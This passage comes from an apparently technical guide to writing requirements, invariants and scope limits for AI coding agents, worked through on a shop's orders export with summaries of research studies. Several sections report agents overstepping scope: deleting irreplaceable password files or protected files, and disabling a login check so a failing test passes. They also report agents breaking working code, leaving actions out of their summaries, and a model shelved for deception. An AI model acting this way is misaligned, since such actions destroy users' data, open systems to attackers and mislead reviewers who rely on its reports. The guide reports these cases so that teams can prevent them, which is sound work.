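Writing a requirements document improved the software even without user input, and it takes little effort, which makes it useful for any team whose customers are hard to reach. Asking questions improved the software further, but these figures probably overstate the benefit, because few real customers have 193 requirements in mind. Chen and colleagues also reconstructed the requirements from materials that included test cases and grading criteria, so the simulated user's answers could reveal much of what the graders would look for.

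The simulated users came in three types, modelled on real conversations with coding agents. The documents scored 0.61 on average after interviews with precise experts, 0.43 with vague users and 0.44 with users who changed their minds. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with an expert but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague user. Only 20% of its questions uncovered a requirement, the lowest share of any model, yet it wrote the best documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, 33%, but wrote the second-worst documents. A model can evidently ask productive questions and still stop too soon or make poor use of the answers.

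The coding agents Claude Code and Codex asked more productive questions than their underlying models did alone, but wrote worse requirements documents. After interviews with experts, Claude Code's documents were 15% worse and Codex's were 24% worse. Chen and colleagues suggest having the underlying model write the requirements alone and the coding agent implement them.

### The limits of simulated users

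In most of these studies, a language model plays the user. It replies at once, has the full requirements and never loses patience. A real customer may take days to reply, may not know the answer or may give a wrong one. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that its simulated user may be too cooperative. Li and colleagues had a second model check every reply before the agent saw it, which makes the comparison between agents fairer but removes mistaken answers. The vague and changeable users in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* are more realistic, and they lowered the scores.

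Studies with real people are small. The evaluation of *ClarifyGPT* included ten participants. In *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025), computing students compared a coding assistant trained to ask questions with an ordinary one, and found the question-asking assistant's final answers more precise in 82% of cases. However, both assistants used very small models, another language model had drafted the vague requests, and none of the students needed the software requested.

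Li and colleagues examined the conversations with real clients behind their freelance jobs and found that an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the opening request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Paying clients, at least, seem willing to supply many details early. No one has measured how much an agent's questions would help in an ordinary team, and the gains with simulated users are best read as an upper estimate.

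### When a question is worth asking

In the CLARITI study, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, and users could answer a smaller share of them. In a comparison in *CONTRA* that used a small model, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, asked questions on 32.5% of tasks that were already fully specified, against 5% for Claude Code. Yet both agents asked fewer than a tenth of the necessary questions.

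The break-even rule for specifying a ticket also applies to single questions. In the example of the ten programs, a single attempt has a 40% chance of leaving out the last day when the shop wants it included. If the correction takes an hour, guessing adds 24 minutes on average, while the support staff can answer in two minutes. If changing the order of the rows takes five minutes, even a 40% chance of a wrong guess adds only two minutes on average, so the agent might as well choose an order and record the choice.

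### Recording answers and assumptions

An agent's closing summary is an unreliable record of its choices. *CONTRA* describes a test of Claude Code on 40 small changes to Python projects, in which a second model independently reviewed each change. The agent's reports and the reviews together listed 262 decisions, 116 of which appeared only in the reviews. When Claude Code worked alone, it described the gap in the request, its choice and the alternative in only 3% of the decisions it reported. Adding the review raised this share to 46%.

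In one demonstration, an agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a library for fetching web pages. The agent reported success, but the feature needed a newer version of another package than the library required, so people with older versions would not get it. Nobody had decided whether that was acceptable. Recording the choice could let a developer make it before users complained.

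A useful entry for the export might read: "Row order: not specified. Assumed newest first, as on the order history page. The alternative is oldest first. Not yet confirmed." When a person answers, the entry should give their name and the date, so later readers can tell a decision from an assumption.

### Three questions for the orders export

Suppose the agent searches the shop's code and finds that every report counts dates in UTC. It adopts the same rule and notes where it found the rule. It also proposes two assumptions: a limit of 366 days, and a file with only a header line when there are no orders. The support staff can approve all three quickly. The remaining choices depend on what customers want, so the agent includes three questions in the same message. In each one, it asks for something the staff already have or describes a case they can picture, so they can answer without reading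 code.

| Question | Answer from the support staff | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Can you send an example of the order list that customers want? | One customer keeps a spreadsheet with the number, date, status and total of each order. | The export is a CSV file with the columns order id, date, status and total. |
| A customer chooses 1 to 31 March. Should an order placed at noon on 31 March be in the file? | Yes. | The range includes both end dates. |
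| A customer gets a refund of $40. What total should the file show for it? | −40. | Refunds have negative totals. |

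## Writing requirements with inputs, outputs and limits

The answers about the orders export still leave an agent guessing. "The range includes both end dates" does not tell it what to do with a range of three years, or with one that ends before it begins. To turn answers into requirements, the writer takes each operation in turn and states what goes in, what comes out and what happens when something is wrong. The export has one operation:

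| What to state | Orders export |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their valid values | A start date and an end date. The start is no later than the end, and the range covers at most 366 days. |
| Output | A CSV file with four columns and one row for each order |
| Errors | For an invalid range, no file and a message that explains why |
| Boundary cases | An order on the last day is in the file. A range of 366 days works and one of 367 does not. A range without orders gives only a header line. |
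| Measurable limits | 366 days |

The support staff approved the 366-day limit, but filling in the table shows that nobody decided whether the shop should refuse a longer range or shorten it. The developers propose refusing it so that no customer mistakes a shortened file for a complete one, and the staff agree.

Error behaviour is easy to specify incompletely. In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a specification of an existing command-line program by running it, and a second agent rebuild the program with access to that specification. The researchers then examined 50 failed tests. In 26% of them, the specification covered the feature too imprecisely, for example by saying that invalid input causes an error without giving the exit code (the number a program returns when it stops) or the output channel. The specification omitted the behaviour in another 10%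 and got it wrong in 4%. But in 52%, the specification was right and the agent's code didn't follow it, so precise requirements do not remove the need for tests.

Boundary cases deserve exact arithmetic. A range that includes both end dates covers

days = end date − start date + 1

Subtracting 1 January 2025 from 1 January 2026 gives 365, but the range covers 366 days because it includes both dates. An agent that forgets to add the 1 will accept a range of 367 days. Many programs also read "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day, so a search for orders up to 31 March misses one placed at noon that day. The requirement can prevent this by stating that the search includes every order placed before 00:00 UTC on 1 April.

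Words like "fast" need a number, a unit and the conditions under which they apply. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from a network tool whose users must get results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices". Without the device limit, a developer could pass the check by testing on a network of three devices. Another project required its tests to cover at least 80% of the backend code and supplied the command that checks this. The orders export has no time limit because nobody has asked for one. If customers complained about its speed, the limit could be "within 5 seconds for up to 1,000 orders".

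### The EARS sentence patterns

EARS is a small set of sentence patterns that force the writer to say when a requirement applies. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009), in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, developed it at Rolls-Royce while extracting requirements for jet-engine control systems from an airworthiness regulation. Every sentence follows the same order:

`<optional preconditions> <optional trigger> the <system name> shall <system response>`

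The preconditions must already hold when the trigger occurs, and the system must respond if and only if both are true. Five patterns come from this one:

| Pattern | Form | Example from the engine, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Always | The system shall... | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed. |
| Event | **When** something happens, the system shall... | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on. |
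| State | **While** a state lasts, the system shall... | While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a set rate. |
| Optional feature | **Where** the system has a feature, it shall... | Where the system has overspeed protection, it shall test that protection before dispatch. |
| Unwanted event | **If** something goes wrong, **then** the system shall... | If the airspeed reading is faulty, then the control system shall use modelled airspeed. |

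Writers can combine the patterns when the right response to an event depends on the system's state. For example, "While the aircraft is on the ground, when the pilot commands reverse thrust, the system must allow it" and "While the aircraft is in flight, if the pilot commands reverse thrust, then the system must block it." A requirement that left out the aircraft's state would be dangerous either on the ground or in flight.

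Unwanted events have their own pattern because, in the experience of Mavin and colleagues, they are a major source of missing requirements. The pattern also makes gaps easy to spot, since a specification with many "When" sentences and no "If" sentences probably omits error cases.

Rewriting 36 requirements from the regulation produced 47 shorter ones, and the average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. The team counted eight kinds of problem before and after. Five disappeared, including untestable requirements and compound ones, while ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness became less common. The test favoured the patterns, because the team had refined them on the same 36 requirements and did the counting itself. The team also warned that omissions might remain, because there was no evidence that the rewriting had caught every missing requirement.

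EARS does little to prevent vague system responses. One rewritten requirement is that the system "shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations". The sentence is grammatical, but an engineer still has to find out how large an oscillation is unacceptable. The patterns also do not detect contradictions, which the study left out because the regulation had none.

### Given-When-Then scenarios

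An EARS sentence states a rule, whereas a Given-When-Then scenario, the form used in behaviour-driven development, works through one example of it. In an example from *PICKLES* (2026), a paper on a requirements language, a customer has 100 euros, withdraws 20 and is left with 80. Writers usually put scenarios in Gherkin, a simple language that also allows "And" and "But" for extra steps. According to *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), it has a "Scenario Outline" too, which runs one scenario with several sets of values from a table of examples. That suits boundaries:

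```
Scenario: An order on the last day is in the file
  Given a customer placed an order at 12:00 UTC on 31 March 2026
  When the customer exports 1 March 2026 to 31 March 2026
  Then the file contains that order

Scenario Outline: The longest range
  Given a signed-in customer
  When the customer exports 1 January 2025 to <end date>
  Then the shop <response>

  Examples:
    | end date       | response                            |
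    | 1 January 2026 | returns a file                      |
    | 2 January 2026 | refuses and states the 366-day limit |
```

Each scenario should have one *When*. With two actions, a failure doesn't show which of them caused it.

Writing scenarios exposes vagueness that EARS allows, because the writer has to choose actual dates and amounts. Support staff can also read them and point out errors. However, scenarios only test the examples they contain, so a cash machine that set every balance to 80 euros after a withdrawal would pass the *PICKLES* scenario. The export therefore needs both forms, with EARS sentences for the rules and scenarios for the edge cases where agents are likely to make mistakes.

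### The orders export in full

| No. | Requirement | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | When a customer requests an export for a valid date range, the shop shall return a CSV file with a header line and exactly one row for each of that customer's orders in the range. | Event |
| R2 | The file shall have the columns order id, date, status and total, in that order. | Always |
| R3 | The shop shall treat a date range as valid only if the start date is no later than the end date and the range covers at most 366 days, counting both dates. | Always |
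| R4 | The shop shall count an order as in the range if the customer placed it at or after 00:00 UTC on the start date and before 00:00 UTC on the day after the end date. | Always |
| R5 | If a customer requests an export for an invalid date range, then the shop shall return no file and shall show a message that states which rule in R3 the range breaks. | Unwanted event |
| R6 | When the date range is valid but contains none of the customer's orders, the shop shall return a CSV file with the header line and nothing else. | Event |
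| R7 | The file shall show refunds with negative totals, so that a refund of $40 appears as −40. | Always |

Without the word "valid", R1 would contradict R5 by requiring a file for a range of 400 days. The number 366 appears only in R3, so a developer who changes the limit has only one place to update. R6 follows from R1 but is stated separately because an agent might otherwise treat an empty result as an error. R6 begins with "When" because the shop considers an empty file a normal answer.

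The words "that customer's" in R1 imply a security requirement, which needs to be stated separately and more fully. The list also omits the row order, which is already recorded as an assumption, and the date column's format, which the agent can record as an assumption too.

### Filling in a template is not enough

In an experiment by Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, 72 people who had studied requirements engineering each wrote a small Python program with ChatGPT-4o. Half of them built a tool that suggests meeting times. The others built one that checks whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. A third of the participants wrote no specification. Another third filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, Given-When-Then criteria, constraints and assumptions. The template for the rest also asked for invariants,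 forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid results. Each program then faced 33 hidden tests:

| Specification | Tests failed, out of 33 | Invariant tests failed | Edge-case tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 93% | 48% |
| Basic template | 19.7 | 85% | 48% |
| Fuller template | 11.4 | 31% | 31% |

The basic template cut failures by 8.7% and the fuller one by 47.2%. People without a specification overestimated their programs' scores by about 23 percentage points, while those with the fuller template underestimated theirs by 22.

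The size of the benefit is uncertain. In an adjusted analysis, the advantage of the fuller template was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also relied partly on "plausible domain rules" that the task descriptions did not state, so participants did better if they happened to think of the same rules as the researchers. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

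Specifications with acceptance criteria, such as Given-When-Then statements, had much lower odds of passing a test. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that this is because such criteria appear more often in harder specifications. A simpler explanation may be that the people who included them were mainly those who used the basic template, since the fuller one, as printed in the paper, has no line for acceptance criteria.

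Notation seems to matter less than content. On 50 programs, the *SpecFirst* agents passed 55.9% of tests without a specification, 60.7% with a free-form one, 61.7% with Given-When-Then scenarios and formal "must" wording, and 62.6% with plain text under six headings. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) compared ways of describing a program's architecture in 15 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prose scored 8.42 on average and a diagram with a list of constraints scored 8.50, but the diagram used 2.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). A team can choose whichever form helps its members notice what is missing.

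### The EPIC study

To learn what good specifications contain, Claudino and colleagues compared the qualities that ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 expects of requirements with the guidance for nine spec-driven development tools. They arrived at ten qualities, seven of which came directly from the standard. The other three cover the plans and task lists that accompany a specification when an agent does the work.

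They then searched GitHub for projects that used specifications to guide agents, and narrowed 850 candidates to 114. Two researchers scored each project from 0 to 3 on all ten qualities. In two rounds of practice scoring, they agreed exactly on 80% and then 83% of the scores. From the best specifications for each quality they extracted 40 recurring practices, which form the EPIC framework:

| Quality | Practices | What a reviewer looks for |
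|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 5 | Each requirement has one meaning, and a marker shows every undecided point. |
| Singular | 5 | Each requirement states one obligation. |
| Verifiable | 4 | The text says how to check the result and when the work is finished. |
| Dependency control | 4 | The text lists what the work relies on and what to do if that fails. |
| Complete | 5 | Exceptional cases and technical limits are there, as well as the main function. |
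| Conforming | 3 | The documents follow the project's template and number their requirements. |
| Consistent | 4 | A term means the same thing in every document. |
| Comprehensible | 3 | A newcomer can tell what the product is and find the details. |
| Scope discipline | 3 | Required behaviour is separate from design decisions. |
| Implementation planning | 4 | The plan gives the technical context, the data structures and the result of each task. |

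A review of 30 blog posts, guides and similar sources added no further practices. Fifteen practitioners then rated the list, and a majority endorsed each item. Fourteen agreed that obligations should be worded consistently, and one of these said their team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. But one developer saw less need for numerical limits because "now the AI figures this out". The researchers recruited the participants through their own network and referrals, and did not ask them to try the framework on a project.

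Finally, the study compared each project's total score with its code and history. The figures are medians, and the bugs and vulnerabilities are those flagged by SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults:

| Measure | Lowest scores (18 or less) | Middle scores (19–22) | Highest scores (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
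| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |

The first row shows the study's most striking result, but the second suggests another explanation for it. A project with a dozen contributors is more likely to have someone who reviews changes before they are merged, which prevents later fixes. It may also add features faster, so that fixes make up a smaller share of its commits. It has more reason to write good specifications, because more people need to coordinate. Well-run projects may also do everything better, including specifications. The study did not adjust for size, age or programming language, and Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as hypotheses to test.

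The measure of bug fixing is also rough. It counts commits whose messages begin with words such as "fix" or "hotfix", so a team that writes "Resolve crash" instead appears to have fewer bugs.

The results for bugs and vulnerabilities were mixed. Bug density fell slightly as scores rose across the whole sample, but the top and bottom groups did not differ significantly. Vulnerabilities differed significantly between those two groups but showed no significant trend across the sample. Bugs and vulnerabilities were both most common in the middle group, which is hard to reconcile with a steady benefit from better specifications. The study used one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value for the trend in bug density, from 0.035 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

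### What to build, or also how?

EPIC keeps required behaviour separate from design decisions, and many specialists think a specification should contain only the behaviour. Mavin and colleagues include statements about how to build a system among the eight faults they list. Most tool makers interviewed for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* keep design details out of the specification or move them to a separate document. Most of the tool users put them in, and about three-quarters of the specifications in the study's sample of public projects contain some.

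The best reason to leave out the "how" is that the behaviour outlasts the code. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a whole program may be regenerated with the next model update, so it recommends reviewing the specification instead of every line of code. If R1 named a particular CSV library, each new version of the export would have to use it, even after a better one appeared. Support staff can also check R1 to R7 themselves, which they could not do if half the text were about database queries.

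*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can tell how many tests or examples are enough without knowing the program's structure. Suppose two designs each allow 1,024 programs, only one of them right. In the first design, each test eliminates one wrong program, so being certain of the right one takes 1,023 tests. In the second, each test eliminates half of the remaining programs, so ten are enough. If the agent picks the first design, ten well-chosen tests will probably let a wrong program through.

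Their remedy is for a person to write a *skeleton*, an outline in code of the data types, modules and functions, and let the agent fill it in. They tested four models with different kinds of specification. Structural specifications raised the average share of tests passed from 29.0% to 74.2% on one set of programs and from 71.7% to 89.2% on another. Specifications of behaviour alone, including EARS sentences and tests, added at most 9.4 percentage points. Even when the agent could run a finished copy of the program and observe any of its behaviour, a skeleton with a short contract for each function raised the score from 64.0% to 70.9%.

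These gains probably overstate what a skeleton would do for an ordinary ticket. The researchers derived each skeleton from a finished, working program, so the hardest design decisions were already made and known to be good. A developer who starts from a ticket might draw up a poor skeleton, and the agent would build on it. In the tests, the agent also wrote programs from scratch, whereas the orders export is added to existing shop software whose structure the agent can read.

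Tool users give a more modest reason for including the "how". They say the agent lacks some of the knowledge it needs, so they add details of internal systems, domain rules and steps at which they expect it to fail. *AfterVibe* (2026), which describes a way to extract specifications from finished coding sessions, uses a similar rule. Its specifications stay abstract except for essential design decisions and "undiscoverable facts", such as names and thresholds that the agent cannot infer from its surroundings. By that rule, the export's specification needn't explain how the shop looks up orders, because the code shows it. If the shop planned to replace its order database next month, the specification should include that plan.

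Much of the disagreement is about which document should contain the implementation details. Piskala keeps them out of the specification and puts the technology and data structures in a separate plan that the agent also receives. EPIC does the same. The remaining question is whether a person or the agent should write that plan, and the skeleton results suggest a person should when the design is difficult.

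### Too loose, too tight, too long

A requirement is too loose if it accepts programs that nobody wants, and too tight if it rejects programs that would do perfectly well. Here is one of each for the export:

| Draft | Problem | Better |
|---|---|---|
| The export shall handle long date ranges sensibly. | Refusing the range, silently shortening it and sending the file by email the next day could all pass as sensible. | R3 and R5 |
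| The export shall build the file in a temporary database table and return it within 50 milliseconds. | Customers cannot see the table, and would not mind waiting a second. | R1, with a realistic time limit if customers need one |

People seem to write longer task descriptions for AI than for colleagues. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), participants described the same work once for a person and once for an AI. The descriptions averaged 175 words for the person and 346 for the AI. The title refers to how participants gave people a general direction but gave the AI a fixed route.

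Extra detail can do harm even when it is correct. When Golatkar and colleagues added overly detailed contracts to their best skeletons, the models passed fewer tests, especially the smaller models. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analysed 47 programming problems on which less precise wording consistently led to better code. Because the study selected these problems for that improvement, they don't show that vagueness helps in general, but they do show that an added phrase can mislead a model. Piskala advises adding detail only until one reasonable interpretation is left. To apply this to a finished draft, a writer can cut any sentence whose removal wouldn't make an unwanted program acceptable.

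A longer list is also more likely to contain contradictions. Suppose a developer later adds a requirement from another ticket: "If an export contains no orders, then the shop shall show an error." This contradicts R6, and an agent that reads both may follow either one without mentioning the conflict. Both are well-formed EARS requirements, so each would pass a review on its own. To find the conflict, someone has to compare the new requirement with every existing one that covers the same situation, which is much easier with seven requirements than with seventy.

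## Stating what must stay unchanged

R1 to R7 describe only the export, so they permit any change to the rest of the shop. Suppose the shop stores a refund as a positive amount with the status "refunded". To satisfy R7, the agent could add the minus sign when it writes the CSV file, change the shared function that calculates an order's total, or rewrite the stored refunds as negative numbers. All three approaches produce the right file. But changing the shared function would also alter the totals on the order history page, and rewriting the stored refunds would cause an accounting script that subtracts refunds from sales to add them instead.

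An agent that causes such a regression has still met every requirement it received. Nobody wrote "the order history page shows the same totals as before", because people who write tickets describe what they want to change. The page's behaviour, the format of the stored orders and everything that other programs rely on are requirements too, but most exist only in the code, and it is rarely clear from the code which behaviour somebody depends on.

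### How often agents break working code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured such damage over long runs of work. They took 140 open-source Python projects and turned stretches of their history into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code that the previous request had left behind. After every request, a separate program ran hidden tests of the new behaviour and of everything before it, but the agent never learned the results. Ten models attempted each chain eight times:

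| Model | Attempts that ended with every test passing | Attempts in which a working test broke at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 42.8% |
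| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 42.4% |

A judge model then labelled the cause of each failure. Regressions were the most common cause of a chain's first failure for all ten models, accounting for 37% to 55% of first failures. The labels are rough, since two judge models agreed on only 55% of failures in an earlier round, but the test results alone show a similar pattern. In 31% to 45% of failed chains, the first failure was that a previously passing test broke. In another 4% to 8%, a test broke and the new behaviour was also faulty.

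Of 1,251 regressions that broke an existing test, 1,111 (89%) broke a test of work the agents had done for an earlier request in the same chain. In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make a library's decorators (wrappers that add behaviour to a function) stackable. It searched the project's history for "prior compatibility expectations" and found that the latest commit had only just added the decorators. That commit was the model's own work on request 8, but it concluded that it had no earlier contract to preserve, redesigned the decorators and broke two tests. Checking the history was sensible, but nobody had recorded that existing uses of the decorators must keep working.

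These rates may not apply to an ordinary team. The agents could not run the hidden tests, whereas a team that keeps its acceptance tests in the repository gives the next agent a chance to notice the damage. Tests the agents wrote themselves barely reduced the failures. Many of the projects were also small. A second judge model reran 1,733 doubtful cases and attributed 795 of them, about a sixth of all failures, to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

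Even a small risk adds up over a series of requests. If each request has a 5% chance of breaking something, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one breakage in 20 requests is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

At a 5% failure rate per request, the chance of at least one failure in 20 requests is 64%, although any single request looks safe. In the BOBA chains, requests on code that was still undamaged failed 3% to 6% of the time, counting both regressions and faulty new behaviour. A constant failure rate for each model predicted its share of flawless chains to within three percentage points. Regressions alone were rarer, occurring in 23% to 43% of attempts, or roughly 1.3% to 2.8% per request. A 5% rate is therefore realistic for all failures combined but pessimistic for regressions.

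Requests can't be assumed to fail independently once something has gone wrong. Requests on damaged code failed about twice as often, partly because hard requests tended to follow one another, and only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again. Cuadron and Gupta also tried telling the agent "verification failed" after each failed request and allowing one repair. This raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but it also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points. A repair request therefore needs the same limits as the original task.

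### Finding the requirements nobody wrote down

A team doesn't have to list everything its software does, only what the change could affect. The search has six steps:

1. **List what the change will touch.** The agent can draft a list of the functions, files and database tables involved before it edits anything.
2. **Find the callers.** Search for all the code that calls, imports or extends those functions, and then for whatever calls that code. A search of the repository misses programs kept elsewhere, such as a mobile app or a partner's script, so check the server's access logs and ask the people who run them.
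3. **Run the existing tests.** Save the results from before the change, so that nobody blames the agent for an old failure. Where there are no tests, record what the code currently produces for a few typical inputs.
4. **List the public interfaces.** These are the things that people or other programs use by name, including web addresses, function parameters, field names, file formats and error codes.
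5. **Check the stored data.** Find out which programs read it, whether the new code can read old records, and whether the existing code can read anything the new code will write.
6. **Decide what must stay.** If some existing behaviour turns out to be a bug, the team can correct it under a separate ticket, where a reviewer will expect it to change.

The orders interface is the web address where the shop's mobile app fetches a customer's orders. For the orders export, the developers might find the following.

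| Where they look | What they find | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | The order history page and the sales report share one function for finding orders and another for calculating totals. | What the page and the report show |
| Existing tests | Tests cover the page and the report, but not the accounting script. | The test results, and the script's output for a sample month |
| Public interfaces | The mobile app expects refunds as positive amounts. | The fields of the orders interface and their meaning |
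| Stored data | The accounting script reads the order tables every night. | The structure of the tables and the records in them |

The accounting script is the easiest of these to miss. It has no tests, and because it reads the database directly, a search for callers of the order functions wouldn't find it.

### A map from code to tests

On a large project, running every test after each edit takes too long, while running only the tests next to the changed file misses indirect effects. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) automates part of the search for affected tests with a tool that reads a Python project before the agent starts. The tool records which functions call each other, which files import which, which classes inherit from others and which tests exercise which code. It then writes a text file that lists the affected tests for each source file. After making a change, the agent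 looks up the files it edited, runs the tests listed for them and fixes any failures.

The main trial used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and one small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, in a compressed version that runs on consumer hardware. The agent worked with its default instructions, with added instructions to write tests before code, or with those instructions and the map:

| Instructions | Tasks with a submitted change | Working tests that broke | Changes that broke at least one test | Tasks solved |
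|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86 | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 30.2% | 31 |
| Test-first | 75 | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 33.3% | 31 |
| Test-first, with the map | 74 | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) | 33.3% | 29 |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know which tests to check, and that general instructions to work test-first do harm without that information. This is plausible, but six changes produced most of the difference. With default instructions, two changes broke all 402 tests that applied to them. With test-first instructions, four changes broke 683 of the 799. Without those six, the rates would be 1.8% and 1.6%, about the same as with the map.

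The map may have prevented some of the disasters, but on four of the five worst-hit tasks the paper lists, the agent with the map submitted no change. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent held back when the map indicated a risk. However, it submitted almost as few changes with the test-first instructions alone. The share of changes that broke something did not fall, so the trial doesn't show that a map makes ordinary regressions less common.

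In a second trial, a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, used the tool on 25 tasks. The number solved rose from six to eight, which could easily be chance. Both models are much weaker than the best current ones, and a stronger agent might find the right tests without the tool.

Even so, a developer can name the tests that matter in a minute or two. For the export, the developer can use the specification to tell the agent to run the tests for the order history page and the sales report. The accounting script needs a separate check because the map wouldn't include it.

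### What agents do without a stated limit

Agents sometimes change things the task didn't call for. In one scenario in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a directory that contains two junk files, some project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords.

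In another scenario, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was asked to make a failing test for an administrators' page pass. It rewrote the login check to let everyone through and left a comment where the check belonged. The test passed, but the request had specified only the new behaviour and left out the requirement that the page stay closed to anyone without permission.

To find out whether a written limit helps, Qu and colleagues prepared 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside its permitted scope:

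| Model | With a scope statement | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues infer that agents given a scope statement simply match their actions against its text, while agents without one have to work out the limits themselves and often get them wrong. This is a problem for researchers who want to test an agent's judgement, but it suggests that teams can take the easy precaution of stating the limits in the task. A user who asks an agent to tidy a directory knows which file is irreplaceable and can name it in the request.

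The benefit is probably smaller in general than in this pilot, whose scenarios the researchers chose by hand. In a set of 500 scenarios that also varied the wording, the files and the possible mistakes, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs without a stated limit and 11.8% with an explicit one. Chance could explain this 2.6-point difference. The pilot results were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the pilot with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate of overstepping without a stated limit was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

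The choice of agent program had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of the 500 scenarios in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% of completed runs in OpenHands, which more often stops to ask the user. The researchers had switched off the programs' usual requests for confirmation, so teams that leave them on may see less overstepping. In one run with GLM-4.6, however, OpenHands deleted a file marked "do not delete", even though the prompt also stated what was out of scope.

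A newer model can be worse at staying within limits than the one it replaces. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling a launch planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond the original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of keeping to its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions.

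These two faults are worse together. If an agent edits a protected file and leaves the edit out of its summary, a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss it. The reviewer should check the repository's list of changed files instead.

### Whether agents obey the limits they receive

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow written constraints while they work on real code. Each of the 358 tasks came with about eight constraints, such as editing only certain directories, reproducing a bug before fixing it or listing the commands used. The best of 19 combinations of model and agent program, Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source agent Cline, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but satisfied everything on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. The second measure is strict because leaving one item out of the final report counts as much as changing a public interface.

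Limits on what the agent may change were among the easier constraints to meet. In the 14 combinations that the researchers compared most closely, agents met these limits 66.6% of the time on average, compared with 41.0% for instructions about reporting. They still failed to meet them about a third of the time, which is far too often if the limit protects a shop's order records. Adding the constraints did not make the tasks noticeably harder, and the share of completed tasks rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

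A model labelled 38.2% of the failures as cases where the agent overlooked the constraint and 21.9% as cases where the agent gave it lower priority than something else. Failures involving limits on changes mostly fell into the second group. These labels are guesses about the agent's reasons, but they suggest that repeating a limit may not be enough. If changing a protected function looks like the quickest way to get an export working, the agent also needs an instruction for that situation, such as to stop and ask.

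A scope statement is easier to enforce if a program can check it. Four of ANCHOR's automatic checks suit this purpose: the paths the agent changed, the number of files changed, the number of lines changed, and the libraries the code imports. Limits on the number of files or lines are hard to set in advance. The developers' own solutions changed more than two files in 145 of the 358 tasks, so a two-file limit would have ruled out about 40% of them. A list of permitted paths is usually safer, because it follows from what the change needs.

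### Invariants and scope for the orders export

The developers can now turn their findings into a list of invariants and a scope statement that limits what the agent may edit. They need both for the export, because an agent can slow down or break the order history page while editing only permitted files, and it can alter a protected file without failing any tests.

| No. | Invariant |
|---|---|
| I1 | For the same orders, the orders interface returns the same fields and values as before, with refunds as positive amounts. |
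| I2 | For the same orders, the order history page, the sales report and the accounting script show the same order details and totals as before. |
| I3 | Running an export does not change any stored order. |
| I4 | Every test that passed before the change still passes. |
| I5 | Customers can see only their own orders. |

The scope statement names directories and files where it can:

```
MAY CHANGE
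  exports/                  new code for the export
  tests/exports/            new tests for the export
  pages/order_history.html  only to add the export button
  routes.py                 only to add the export's web address

MUST NOT CHANGE
  api/orders/               the orders interface
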